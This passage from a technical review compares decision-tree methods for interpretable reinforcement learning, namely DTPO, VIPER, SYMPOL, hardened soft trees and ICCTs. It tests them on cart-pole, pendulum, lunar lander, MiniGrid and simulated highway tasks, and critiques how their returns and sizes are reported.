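None of the four differences is larger than its standard error. On cart-pole, DTPO's average and standard error are consistent with two trees that always reached the 500-step limit and one that averaged about 481 steps. If that third tree had dropped the pole four steps sooner on average, PPO would have had the higher average. The XOR figures are likewise consistent with two DQNs that scored perfectly and one that scored about 990.

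The results support the more modest claim that small trees often come close to networks. The better network is ahead of the better tree by more than two standard errors on only three problems: acrobot, 3D navigation and tic-tac-toe. On acrobot, the best trees needed about 85 steps to swing up the arm and DQN needed 66. But a gap too small to detect with three seeds may still be real. On swing-up, for example, the best network averaged 155 points more than the best tree, but the networks' scores varied so much that this gap is within two standard errors.

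The trees are far smaller than the neural networks. A PPO network for cart-pole with two layers of 64 units has about 4,600 parameters, while a tree with 16 leaves has at most 15 tests.

### How many leaves each problem needs

Vos and Verwer also trained trees with limits from 2 to 128 leaves on four of the problems. They ran six seeds for each size, with a new DQN teacher for every VIPER run, and highlighted the best result. DTPO used 25 million steps, in 500 batches of 50,000.

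| Problem | Leaves for near-optimal return, best of six seeds | Sizes at which one method leads |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | none reported |
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 8 | none reported |
| Pendulum, two actions | 16 | VIPER at 8 and 16 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 64 or 128 | DTPO at 16, 32, 64 and 128 |

Vos and Verwer write in their text that 64 leaves are enough for near-optimal return on swing-up, but in the caption of their graph they write that the problem needs at least 128. The short version of their paper, presented in November 2024, also describes a 128-leaf tree as near-optimal. They don't define how close to the optimum counts as near, which probably explains the difference.

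A user who trains only one tree may need more leaves or miss the target entirely. On swing-up with 16 leaves, choosing the best run may even have changed which method won. DTPO led in the size experiment, but VIPER had a slightly higher average in the main comparison, 444 against 414. DTPO's results on swing-up varied more, so its best run was further above its average. DTPO also used larger batches in the size experiment, which may have helped. In Vos's dissertation, with a depth limit of 4 and the best of three seeds, VIPER scored 466 and DTPO 273.

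The number of leaves allowed can also overstate the size of the finished tree, because merging neighbouring leaves with the same action removes some tests. Vos reports the sizes after merging in the dissertation's comparison, where each tree could have up to 15 tests. On acrobot, DT-PPO's tree had three tests and VIPER's had 11, with almost equal returns of −87.6 and −87.1. On cart-pole, DT-PPO scored 500 with four tests and VIPER 400 with ten. The average sizes over all 17 problems were closer, at 7.2 tests for DT-PPO and 8.3 for VIPER. Vos notes that VIPER sometimes makes better use of the allowed size, and suggests giving DT-PPO a higher limit and letting merging shrink the tree.

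### Batch size and local optima

DTPO needs large batches because each new tree completely replaces the old one. A neural network changes its weights only slightly after each batch, so it keeps most of what it learned. In DTPO, the old tree affects the new one only through the action probabilities in the current batch. If a situation doesn't come up in that batch, the new tree may lose the right response to it. Vos and Verwer tried batches of 5,000 to 100,000 steps and found that 10,000 worked well on most problems and 50,000 sometimes worked better on complex ones. A fast simulator can collect 15 million steps quickly, but a real robot would take much longer.

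Like other policy-gradient methods, DTPO can also settle on a local optimum, a tree that small changes won't improve although much better trees exist. The dissertation includes three training runs of DT-PPO on each of three problems:

| Problem | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.236 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.4 | 433.2 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −436.7 | −579.3 | −1,093 |

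Vos recommends training several trees and keeping the best. This solves the problem on FrozenLake, but on pendulum even the best of the three runs has a return far below VIPER's −158 in the same comparison. Vos and Verwer suggest that better exploration might help DTPO avoid poor local optima, and that reusing old experience could reduce the number of steps it needs.

Rounding can lower the return too, because the best policy a small tree can represent may be a random one, like the coin toss on the four-cell grid. On pendulum, one DT-PPO run had a higher return than another during training but a lower one after rounding.

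### A later test on pendulum

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Action Environments* (Kaptein, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that Vos co-supervised, repeated the pendulum experiment with the original DTPO settings, 16 leaves and six seeds. The average return was −684 with a standard error of 39, close to the −628 that Vos and Verwer found, so DTPO's weak result on this problem was not due to three unlucky seeds.

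Kaptein then tested whether more torque levels would help. With three evenly spaced torques, including zero, the average improved to −500, though the standard error was 95. With more than three, the average was always worse than with two, falling to −1,029 with 64. Kaptein suggests that 16 leaves may be too few for so many actions, and that neighbouring torques have such similar effects that it is hard to identify the better one with DTPO. Odd numbers of torques tended to do better than even ones, perhaps because they include zero torque, but adding zero to the even sets didn't help.

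Kaptein also adapted DTPO so that each leaf can output any torque within the allowed range, and raised the limit to 32 leaves. Over three seeds, this version reached an average return of about −200, the same as a neural network trained with a variant of PPO. The tree needed about 12.5 million steps to reach that return, and the network about 350,000. Kaptein changed both the actions and the number of leaves, so the experiment doesn't show which change improved the return. VIPER reached about the same return with two torques and 16 leaves.

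## SYMPOL against distilled trees on control tasks and MiniGrid

Unlike DTPO, SYMPOL keeps one tree throughout training and gradually adjusts its tests and actions, much as a neural network is trained. Marton and colleagues, who presented SYMPOL at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, compared it with distilled trees of two sizes on ten tasks. SYMPOL's trees were much smaller than the larger distilled trees, yet they had a higher return on five tasks and were level or slightly behind on the other five. SYMPOL's lead was widest on pendulum, probably because the distillation method worked poorly there.

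### A hard tree with approximate gradients

SYMPOL writes the tree as a formula. Each test outputs 1 if the state passes and 0 if it fails. For each leaf, SYMPOL multiplies the outputs of the tests along the path from the root, using 1 minus the output wherever the path takes the failing branch. The product is 1 for the leaf that the state reaches and 0 for all others. The tree's action is the sum of the leaves' actions, each multiplied by its leaf's product.

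Each test has two rows of numbers, with one entry per feature. The first row holds a score for every feature, and the test uses the feature with the highest score. The second row holds a threshold for every feature, so a test that switches to another feature already has a threshold for it. The outcome of the test is

outcome = round(σ(x − τ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the value of the chosen feature and τ is its threshold.

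For example, with a threshold of 0.10 and a feature value of 0.30, σ(0.20) is 0.55, which rounds to 1. SYMPOL rounds when it runs the tree but not when it calculates derivatives. The hard tree's true derivative is zero, so SYMPOL uses the slope of σ instead, which is about −0.25 with respect to the threshold. It handles the choice of the highest-scoring feature in the same way. These derivatives show which way to adjust each number, and after enough small adjustments, a state goes down a different branch or the node tests a different feature.

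SYMPOL trains its tree with PPO, using a neural network to estimate state values during training. In tasks with discrete actions, each leaf holds a probability for every action. When the action is a continuous value, such as a torque, each leaf holds the mean of a normal distribution.

A gradual change in the tree's parameters can still change the policy suddenly. When the root switches to another feature, many states move to branches that PPO had adjusted for different states. Marton and colleagues reduce this instability by starting with small batches and repeatedly doubling them, up to 128 times the initial size. Small batches allow quick changes early on, and larger ones give steadier gradients later. The training also applies weight decay to the feature scores and leaf values, shrinking them slightly at each update, so that no feature gets too far ahead for another to replace it. Thresholds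 are exempt because they are measured in the feature's units.

### The design of the comparison

Five of the ten tasks are control problems. Cart-pole has a limit of 500 steps. In acrobot, the agent loses about one point per step until the tip of the arm is high enough. In lunar lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a pad, and researchers usually consider the task solved at a return of 200. In this version of mountain car, the agent chooses how hard to push, earns 100 points at the top of the hill and loses points for the force it uses. In pendulum, the agent can choose any torque within a range, whereas Vos and Verwer allowed only two torques.

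SYMPOL and the neural network each trained for 1 million steps. Marton and colleagues tuned both methods' settings with 60 trials per task, then trained each method five times and ran five test episodes after each training run. Each average therefore covers 25 episodes but only five independent training runs. SYMPOL's trees had a maximum depth of 7, which allows up to 128 leaves. A SYMPOL run took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor for four of the control tasks and almost seven minutes for lunar lander, about as long as training the network.

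To make the main distilled trees, Marton and colleagues recorded 25 episodes of the best network and fitted trees of depth 5 and depth 8 to them. The episodes contained roughly 12,500 states, fewer on tasks with short episodes. In the main text they call this a version of DAgger, but their appendix describes behavioural cloning. The tables below list it as simple distillation. They also tested VIPER, which can't handle continuous actions. Their hardened soft trees did far worse than SYMPOL on nine of the ten tasks.

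### Return on the control tasks

All returns in this comparison are undiscounted.

| Task | SYMPOL | Simple distillation, depth 5 | Simple distillation, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 457 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −200 | −169 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 97 | 96 | – | – | 95 |
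| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | – | – | −191 |

On cart-pole, SYMPOL balanced the pole for the full 500 steps in every test episode. The distilled trees dropped it early in some episodes, although their teacher never did. They still scored much higher than VIPER did in Vos and Verwer's experiment, where the teachers were weak.

The methods perform similarly on acrobot and mountain car. Depth-8 distilled trees swing up the acrobot about five steps sooner than SYMPOL, but Marton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. On mountain car, both sizes of distilled tree score two or three points higher than SYMPOL and slightly higher than the network.

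No hard tree in the study learned to land the spacecraft reliably. The best, SYMPOL's, scored −57, almost 300 points below the network. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees may be poorly suited to tasks that model physics. For instance, a safe descent speed depends on height, and single-feature tests can only approximate that relationship. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the soft trees, whose tests combine all features, scored only −124 even before hardening. The result also doesn't rule out trees in general, since Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report an average of 233 for a distilled tree limited to 1,024 leaves.

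SYMPOL leads by more than 500 points on pendulum, but small distilled trees have scored much higher elsewhere. Vos and Verwer's VIPER trees, with at most 16 leaves, averaged −207. A good teacher soon swings the rod up and holds it there, so most of its recorded states are probably close to upright, and a tree fitted to 25 such episodes has few examples of the swing to learn from. More data and more leaves seem to help with continuous torque too, since Ringer and Tokic report −207 for a large distilled tree whose teacher scored −174. SYMPOL's lead is therefore good evidence against cloning a small tree from a few teacher episodes, but weak evidence against distillation in general.

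### Return beside size

The next table gives the average number of nodes, counting tests and leaves.

| Task | SYMPOL | Simple distillation, depth 5 | Simple distillation, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 39.4 | 61.8 | 315.0 |
| Acrobot | 78.6 | 56.5 | 173.0 |
| Lunar lander | 55.0 | 59.8 | 270.2 |
| Mountain car | 23.4 | 61.0 | 311.8 |
| Pendulum | 56.2 | 62.2 | 388.2 |
| Average | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 |

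SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, or about 26 leaves, compared with 31 leaves for the distilled trees at depth 5 and 146 at depth 8. On cart-pole and pendulum, SYMPOL got a higher return than the depth-8 distilled trees with a tree about one-seventh the size. On acrobot, the depth-8 distilled trees finished five steps sooner but had more than twice as many nodes. SYMPOL matched the neural network on cart-pole with about 39 nodes and on mountain car with about 23. It fell slightly short of the network on acrobot and well short on the other two tasks.

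The full tree that SYMPOL trains has 255 nodes, and pruning removes about four-fifths of them. It removes tests whose outcome an earlier test already determines and tests whose threshold lies outside the feature's range. CART doesn't create either kind of test, because each of its splits must separate some records. But it often splits a group into two leaves with the same action, and merging those leaves could make the distilled trees smaller.

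The depth limits also favour SYMPOL slightly, because its trees can have up to seven tests on one path, while a depth-5 tree can have only five. Marton and colleagues did not try limiting the distilled trees' number of leaves instead of their depth.

Even SYMPOL's trees are larger than some tasks require. One of its cart-pole trees has 29 tests, 13 of them on the cart's position. Marton and colleagues point out that the main logic is near the root, in tests of the pole's angle and angular velocity, and that the task can be solved perfectly without the cart's position. Vos's best DT-PPO trees got a perfect score on cart-pole with only four tests. On acrobot, they came within eight points of SYMPOL with three tests, while SYMPOL used about 39.

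The mountain car tree that Marton and colleagues print is easier to follow. It uses six tests to push the car in roughly the direction it is already moving, so the car swings higher each time. The tests of position mostly adjust how hard the tree pushes, which saves force.

### What the stabilising measures contribute

Marton and colleagues removed one component of SYMPOL at a time and reran the control tasks. In the last column, 1 is the best version's return on a task and 0 is a return near the bottom of the range.

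| Version | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 0.99 |
| No weight decay | 416 | −78 | −97 | 0 | −394 | 0.87 |
| Fixed amount of experience per round | 456 | −92 | −178 | −144 | −434 | 0.60 |
| Fixed batch size for gradients | 499 | −82 | −321 | −1,819 | −434 | 0.37 |
| Tree instead of network for state values | 136 | −196 | −277 | −552 | −1,219 | 0.08 |

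The neural network that estimates state values matters most. A tree with 128 leaves can output at most 128 different values, which is probably too few to show whether an action turned out slightly better or worse than expected.

The other components matter on some tasks and hardly at all on others. With a fixed batch size, SYMPOL still solves cart-pole and acrobot but fails badly on mountain car. Kohler and colleagues cite the study as evidence that direct learning often needs extra stabilisation to match imitation. The ablation supports this claim on lunar lander and mountain car, where SYMPOL with a fixed batch size does worse than both sizes of distilled tree, but not on cart-pole and pendulum, where it still beats both.

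### VIPER and simple distillation

VIPER did about as well as simple distillation in this study. On the three control tasks where both ran, their scores at the same depth differed by at most 20 points. VIPER's clearest gain was on acrobot at depth 5, where it scored −77 and simple distillation scored −97. Its largest loss was on lunar lander at depth 8. On the MiniGrid tasks, their scores were almost identical. Marton and colleagues conclude that VIPER's weighted sampling adds little when the trees are small, and cite earlier work that found the same.

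If the appendix describes their simple method correctly, VIPER's collection of states from the student's own runs added little either. This is surprising, since in DAgger's theory most of the benefit comes from that step. VIPER had a large advantage over DAgger in Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, but those trees had hundreds of nodes or more. A depth-5 tree may have too few leaves to benefit from better data.

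### Information loss and what it measures

Marton and colleagues use "information loss" for the drop in return between the model that an algorithm trains and the tree that a person finally reads. For a distilled tree, the trained model is the neural network. For SYMPOL, it is the tree itself. They measure the drop with Cohen's d, a standard statistic that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results:

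d = (average return of the trained model − average return of the final tree) / standard deviation.

By convention, a d above 0.8 counts as large. The table shows the points lost on each task, with d in brackets. A negative number means the final tree did better than the trained model had done in validation.

| Task | SYMPOL | Simple distillation, depth 5 | Simple distillation, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
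| Cart-pole | 0 (0.00) | 54 (0.63) | 24 (1.21) |
| Acrobot | 1 (0.10) | 26 (0.73) | 4 (0.34) |
| Lunar lander | 48 (0.37) | 453 (4.78) | 406 (8.16) |
| Mountain car | −7 (−1.04) | −2 (−2.01) | −1 (−1.17) |
| Pendulum | 18 (0.47) | 1,082 (13.12) | 685 (4.10) |
| Average d | −0.02 | 3.45 | 2.53 |

SYMPOL's information loss is close to zero by construction, because it tests the same tree that it trains. Any remaining loss comes from differences between one set of episodes and another. Information loss can therefore be used to detect an unfaithful copy, but not to judge whether a tree is good. A tree that had learned only to push the cart left would also have an information loss of about zero. On lunar lander, SYMPOL's d is a modest 0.37, although its return is almost 300 points below the network's.

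SYMPOL's average of −0.02 also makes the agreement look closer than it is, because the −1.04 on mountain car offsets the values on the other four tasks, which are all zero or positive.

Dividing by the spread can reverse the order of two trees. On lunar lander, the depth-8 copies lose 47 fewer points than the depth-5 copies, but their d is much higher because their scores vary less. The same happens on cart-pole. On mountain car, where the distilled trees beat their teacher by one or two points, d is far enough below zero to count as a large effect. The returns are more useful than d for choosing between trees.

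### A different training algorithm

To check that SYMPOL doesn't depend on PPO, Marton and colleagues repeated the control tasks with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older policy-gradient method that doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy. They retuned the settings for each method.

| Task | SYMPOL | Simple distillation, depth 5 | Simple distillation, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
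| Cart-pole | 500 | 295 | 223 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −102 | −99 | −78 |
| Lunar lander | −85 | −348 | −367 | 208 |
| Mountain car | 58 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | −502 | −1,467 | −1,526 | −202 |

SYMPOL now beats the distilled trees on all five tasks, though its own return drops on four of them. On mountain car, the teacher network learned to barely push, and the trees copied it. An agent that does this incurs no penalty but never reaches the top, so it scores 0. SYMPOL reached the top often enough to average 58.

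The results on cart-pole and pendulum are more informative, because there the A2C networks did almost as well as the PPO networks but were much harder to copy. On cart-pole, both kinds of network scored 500, but the depth-8 copies averaged 476 with a PPO teacher and only 223 with an A2C teacher. On pendulum, the teachers' returns differed by 11 points, and those of their depth-8 copies differed by 672. A teacher's return is thus a poor predictor of how well a small tree can imitate it. Marton and colleagues suggest that A2C, which is less stable, leaves the network with a less settled policy, but they say this needs further experiments.

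The extra leaves didn't help with A2C teachers either. The depth-8 copies did worse than the depth-5 copies on three of the five tasks.

### MiniGrid

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent turns, moves forward and handles objects. Marton and colleagues let it see a three-by-three window of cells. In Empty-Random, it must find the goal in an empty room from a random start. In DoorKey, it needs a key to open a door. LavaGap has a strip of lava with one gap, in a room five or seven cells wide. In DistShift, the lava and the goal stay in fixed positions. The agent earns 1 minus a small deduction for each step if it reaches the goal, and 0 if it fails.

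| Task | SYMPOL | Simple distillation, depth 5 | Simple distillation, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-Random | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
| DoorKey | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| LavaGap, width 5 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| LavaGap, width 7 | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.456 | 0.801 | 0.760 |
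| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL comes close to the network or beats it on every task. Marton and colleagues attribute this to the features, which are categories instead of measurements. A single test can check whether the cell ahead contains lava, which is the information the agent needs. The tree doesn't have to approximate a diagonal boundary, as it does in lunar lander.

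The distilled trees do as well as SYMPOL on three tasks and clearly worse on Empty-Random and the wider LavaGap. Marton and colleagues suggest that randomness and lava make policies for these two tasks harder to copy. A success is worth about 0.95, so we can estimate success counts from the scores. On the wider LavaGap, the depth-5 distilled trees reached the goal in about 12 of 25 episodes, the depth-8 trees in 21, the network in 20 and SYMPOL in all 25. The network's five failures could all come from one bad training run out of five, so its low score may be bad luck, and some of the distilled trees' failures may come from the network they copied. On Empty-Random, the network was reliable and the loss came from distillation.

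On DistShift, SYMPOL is slightly behind because it takes a longer route, about 17 steps instead of 13 under MiniGrid's usual scoring. The detour comes from its tree, which has only three tests. The agent turns left if the cell diagonally ahead on its left is not empty. If that cell is empty, the agent moves forward unless there is lava in front. In effect it follows the wall, which happens to lead to the goal, although the tree never tests for the goal.

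Marton and colleagues noticed this by reading the tree and confirmed it by moving the goal and the lava, which left the agent stuck. The uninterpretable policies failed the same way. The researchers then retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava placed at random. The new tree has seven tests, four of which check for the goal, and it solves the changed layouts.

### Limits that Marton reported later

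*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), the doctoral thesis of SYMPOL's first author, repeats the returns, tree sizes and A2C scores from the conference paper and adds no newer results on these tasks, but it discusses the method's weaknesses more openly. The approximate gradients can show that a test uses a poor feature, but not which feature would be better, so the search for good tests is partly trial and error. Trees deeper than about ten levels are also difficult because SYMPOL stores the full tree, and each extra level doubles its size. This rules out policies that need one very long path and few other branches.

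Marton also proposes two ways to combine direct learning with distillation. One is to train the tree by gradients on the teacher's action probabilities instead of only its chosen actions, so that the tree learns where the teacher is unsure. The other is to start from a tree built by CART and improve all its tests together. For control tasks, the second would give SYMPOL a working policy copied from the teacher, which it could then correct using the reward.

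## Soft trees made hard, from cart-pole to simulated driving

SYMPOL keeps its tree hard throughout training. An older approach trains a soft tree, which blends all its branches, and rounds it into a hard tree at the end. This hardening usually lowers the return, sometimes to the level of a random policy. Interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) avoid this drop because they also stay hard during training. ICCTs with a fixed action in each leaf did about as well as trees distilled with DAgger on six control and driving tasks. ICCTs with a small formula in each leaf did better, but the number of leaves no longer measures their size.

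### What hardening does to a policy

Silva and colleagues presented their soft trees at the AISTATS conference in 2020. Every node uses all the features at once and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

μ = 1/(1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the features, b is a threshold, and α determines how sharply μ rises around b. The state follows both branches, with weight μ on one and 1 − μ on the other. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree averages these probabilities over all the leaves, weighting each leaf by the product of the branch weights along its path. The output changes smoothly with every parameter, so a policy-gradient method can train the tree like a neural network.

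Silva and colleagues preferred policy gradients to Q-learning after analysing a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. They calculated the thresholds at which each method's updates would stop changing the threshold. Q-learning had five, only one of them at the optimum, and policy gradients had one, at about 2.465.

Hardening takes three steps:

1. In each node, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the rest.
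2. Divide b by that weight to get the feature's threshold, and replace μ with a yes-or-no test.
3. In each leaf, keep only the most likely action.

In an example with invented numbers, a one-node soft tree for cart-pole has weights of 4 for the pole's angle and 5 for its angular velocity, with b = 0 and α = 10. The first leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the pole leans 0.15 radians to the right and is turning back to the left at 0.05 radians per second, the weighted sum is 4 × 0.15 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.35. Then μ is 0.97, and the tree pushes right with probability 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.88.

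Hardening drops the angle, because its weight of 4 is less than the angular velocity's weight of 5, and leaves the test "angular velocity > 0". The state fails this test, so the hard tree pushes left. The action flips even though the angle contributed more than twice as much to the sum as the velocity did. A feature's weight also depends on its units, so the largest weight may not belong to the most important feature.

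Removing the blend can also change the action, even if the node uses only one feature. If μ is 0.6 and the two leaves push right with probabilities 0.55 and 0.05, the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.35 and usually goes left. The hard tree follows only the first leaf and takes its more likely action, so it always goes right.

### The original results

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees with PPO on four tasks: cart-pole, lunar lander, a wildfire simulation in which two drones lose points for being far from two spreading fires, and a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. They tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves and networks with up to 32 hidden layers, and reported the best size of each. To make the distilled trees, they recorded the actions of the best model on each task and fitted an ordinary tree to them, without DAgger. Returns are undiscounted.

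| Task | Leaves in best soft tree | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | 32 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | 32 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II battle | 8 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 | 6.6 |

The hardened trees beat the distilled ones on every task. Hardening barely lowered the return on cart-pole, but it cut the return on lunar lander by 186 points and the StarCraft score by about a third.

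The sevenfold advantage that Silva and colleagues report on cart-pole is mostly due to a baseline of unusually poor distilled trees. Depth-5 trees that Marton and colleagues made in a similar way averaged 446 on the same task.

The hardened tree's score of 499.5 is also difficult to explain if it had only two leaves, and therefore one test. In Kohler and colleagues' 2026 experiments, one-test trees averaged at most about 185 of 200 steps.

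### Why later hardened trees did worse

Vos and Verwer found in 2023 that trees of this kind did no better than random on the small problems they used for OMDT. That result alone doesn't show whether the training or the hardening failed.

Marton and colleagues measured the return before and after hardening, over five training runs. Their soft trees learned cart-pole perfectly, but the hardened versions scored 128 out of 500. On pendulum the return fell from −310 to −1,343, and on the wider LavaGap it fell from 0.953 to 0.381. On DistShift it fell only from 0.954 to 0.932.

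Tuning may account for part of this. Marton and colleagues chose the settings that gave the soft tree the highest return, then hardened that tree. Two soft trees with equal returns can perform very differently after hardening, and selecting by soft-tree return cannot distinguish them. But Silva and colleagues also selected their trees before hardening and lost little return on cart-pole, so luck or tree size may matter as well.

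The strongest evidence that the method itself is at fault comes from a group that includes Silva. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced ICCTs, and Paleja, Chen and colleagues extended the work in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023). They compared soft trees, the same trees after hardening, and ICCTs with equal numbers of leaves.

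An ICCT runs as a hard tree with one feature per test, even during training, and takes only its derivatives from a soft version, as SYMPOL does. The program computes each choice as

hard choice + soft choice − soft choice,

and treats the last term as a constant when it takes derivatives. The two soft terms cancel in value, so the tree acts on the hard choice, but the derivative is that of the soft one.

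The experiments covered six tasks with continuous actions. Inverted pendulum is a version of cart-pole with a variable push and a maximum score of 1,000. Lunar lander has variable thrust. In lane keeping, the agent steers along a curving lane. In the other three tasks, it drives one car among simulated human drivers and tries to keep traffic flowing on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure-eight track. Paleja and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards varied actions. Each tree in this table has a linear formula in every leaf.

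| Task | Leaves | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 289.0 | −126.6 | 300.5 |
| Lane keeping | 16 | 469.7 | −39,826 | 476.6 |
| Single-lane ring | 16 | 120.1 | 97.9 | 120.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 16 | 1,243.8 | 639.6 | 1,248.6 |
| Figure-eight | 16 | 1,010.9 | 245.5 | 994.1 |

The ICCTs have the same form and size as the hardened trees, so small trees can do these tasks. Hardening after training failed to produce trees that could. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but the gap appears on all six tasks and on lunar lander in the original 2020 results.

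### ICCTs against distilled trees

Paleja and colleagues also distilled their largest neural network into trees, once by simple cloning and once with DAgger. The distilled trees have a fixed action in each leaf, so the fairest comparison is with ICCTs that also have fixed-action leaves. The table gives mean returns, with the number of parameters in brackets.

| Task | Cloned tree | DAgger tree | ICCT, fixed actions | ICCT, two features per leaf | Largest network |
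|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 155.0 (766) | 776.6 (94) | 984.0 (125) | 1,000 (29) | 1,000 (67,329) |
| Lunar lander | −285.5 (1,022) | 184.7 (126) | 192.4 (157) | 258.4 (101) | 298.5 (68,610) |
| Lane keeping | −359.0 (766) | 395.2 (46) | 374.2 (61) | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 123.2 (94) | 121.5 (46) | 120.5 (61) | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring | 503.2 (1,022) | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,271.7 (77) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
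| Figure-eight | 831.1 (766) | 1,113.8 (46) | 1,003.8 (61) | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

With fixed actions, ICCTs and DAgger trees perform about equally well. Both have 32 leaves on the first two tasks and 16 on three of the driving tasks. On the multi-lane ring, the DAgger tree has 31 leaves and the ICCT has 16. ICCTs do better on inverted pendulum and the multi-lane ring, by about four standard errors each. DAgger does better by a similar margin on the figure-eight and by about two standard errors on the single-lane ring. The differences on the other two tasks are well within what chance could produce.

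On inverted pendulum, distillation missed a better 32-leaf tree. The teacher scored a perfect 1,000 and the 32-leaf trees distilled from it averaged 777, but an ICCT with 32 leaves reached 984.

DAgger made a much larger difference here than in the SYMPOL study, where VIPER did little better than cloning. On lane keeping, cloned trees with 256 leaves scored −359, while DAgger trees with 16 leaves scored 395. Someone who compared ICCTs only with the cloned trees would conclude that direct learning is much better than distillation.

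Both kinds of 32-leaf tree also scored close to 200, the usual mark of success, on lunar lander, whereas SYMPOL's trees averaged −57. The results are not directly comparable, because SYMPOL's version of the task had a few fixed engine commands instead of variable thrust. But they suggest that SYMPOL's low score wasn't due to its trees being hard.

When each leaf can use a formula with two features, ICCTs clearly outperform DAgger on four tasks and match it on the other two. On the driving tasks, though, these trees have about two to three times as many parameters as the DAgger trees. Paleja and colleagues did not include a distilled tree with linear leaves, which would have been a fairer comparison.

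The reported 33% advantage of ICCTs over neural networks on the multi-lane ring compares the best ICCT with the average of three networks. The smallest network, with only 221 parameters, scored 646. The best, with 3,266 parameters, scored 1,239.5, about 3% below the best ICCT. The largest network's average of 1,011.9 is uncertain, with a standard error of 141.

### Two simulated highways

Paleja and colleagues then modelled stretches of two highways, I-94 in Michigan and I-280 in California. The agent receives 19 features, including the distances and speeds of nearby cars, and controls acceleration and steering. In these experiments they compared ICCTs only with neural networks, not with distilled trees.

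In the I-94 simulation, the best of five ICCTs had four leaves, two features per leaf and 49 parameters. Over ten test episodes it averaged a return of 911, compared with 897 to 907 for three networks, and made no unsafe lane changes. The other four ICCTs made between 7 and 30. The network with 46 parameters made 13, the one with 862 made none, and the one with 71,426 made 3. The ICCTs therefore varied more in safety than one would expect from their returns, and a user would have to test several before choosing one.

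The simulator prevents crashes by braking, so Paleja and colleagues counted any deceleration above 10 metres per second squared as a collision. Only the largest network had one. On the I-280, ICCTs with two features per leaf and either two or eight leaves earned significantly higher returns than the networks.

### Counting size when leaves hold formulas

A linear leaf's output can vary with the state, so one linear leaf can replace a large tree whose leaves each have a fixed action.

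Suppose the best action is x + y, where both features range from 0 to 1, and an error of up to 0.05 is acceptable. A single linear leaf gives the exact answer without any tests. A leaf with a fixed action covers a rectangle, and the best action can vary by at most 0.1 across it, so the rectangle's width and height can total at most 0.1. The largest such rectangle is a square with sides of 0.05, which covers 1/400 of the area. An ordinary tree therefore needs at least 400 leaves.

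The lunar lander results show a milder version of this. ICCTs with fixed actions scored 192 with 32 leaves, and ICCTs with one feature per leaf scored 190 with eight. The second tree has a quarter as many leaves as the first, but a little under half as many parameters (69 compared with 157).

Parameter counts can also be inconsistent. Paleja and colleagues count three parameters for each test in an ICCT but two for each test in a distilled tree, although a test in a finished ICCT also reduces to one feature and one threshold. A tree with 15 tests and 16 leaves, each with one fixed action, therefore has 3 × 15 + 16 = 61 parameters as an ICCT and 2 × 15 + 16 = 46 as a distilled tree.

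*SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, adds a switch to every test of an ICCT-like tree and penalises tests that stay on, so the tree can shrink during training. On lunar lander, with all eight features available in each leaf, the tree shrank to a single leaf and scored 285, compared with 287 for a neural network.

With no tests left, this policy is no longer a tree in any useful sense. It consists of two linear formulas, one for each engine control, with 16 weights and two constants in total. The thesis lists it as having one leaf, a count that leaves out the formulas, and 221 parameters, which include the parts that training switched off. The result suggests that much of the ICCTs' success on lunar lander comes from their formulas. Silva and colleagues had already found that the best of their networks on cart-pole and lunar lander had no hidden layers, so it was also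 a set of linear formulas.

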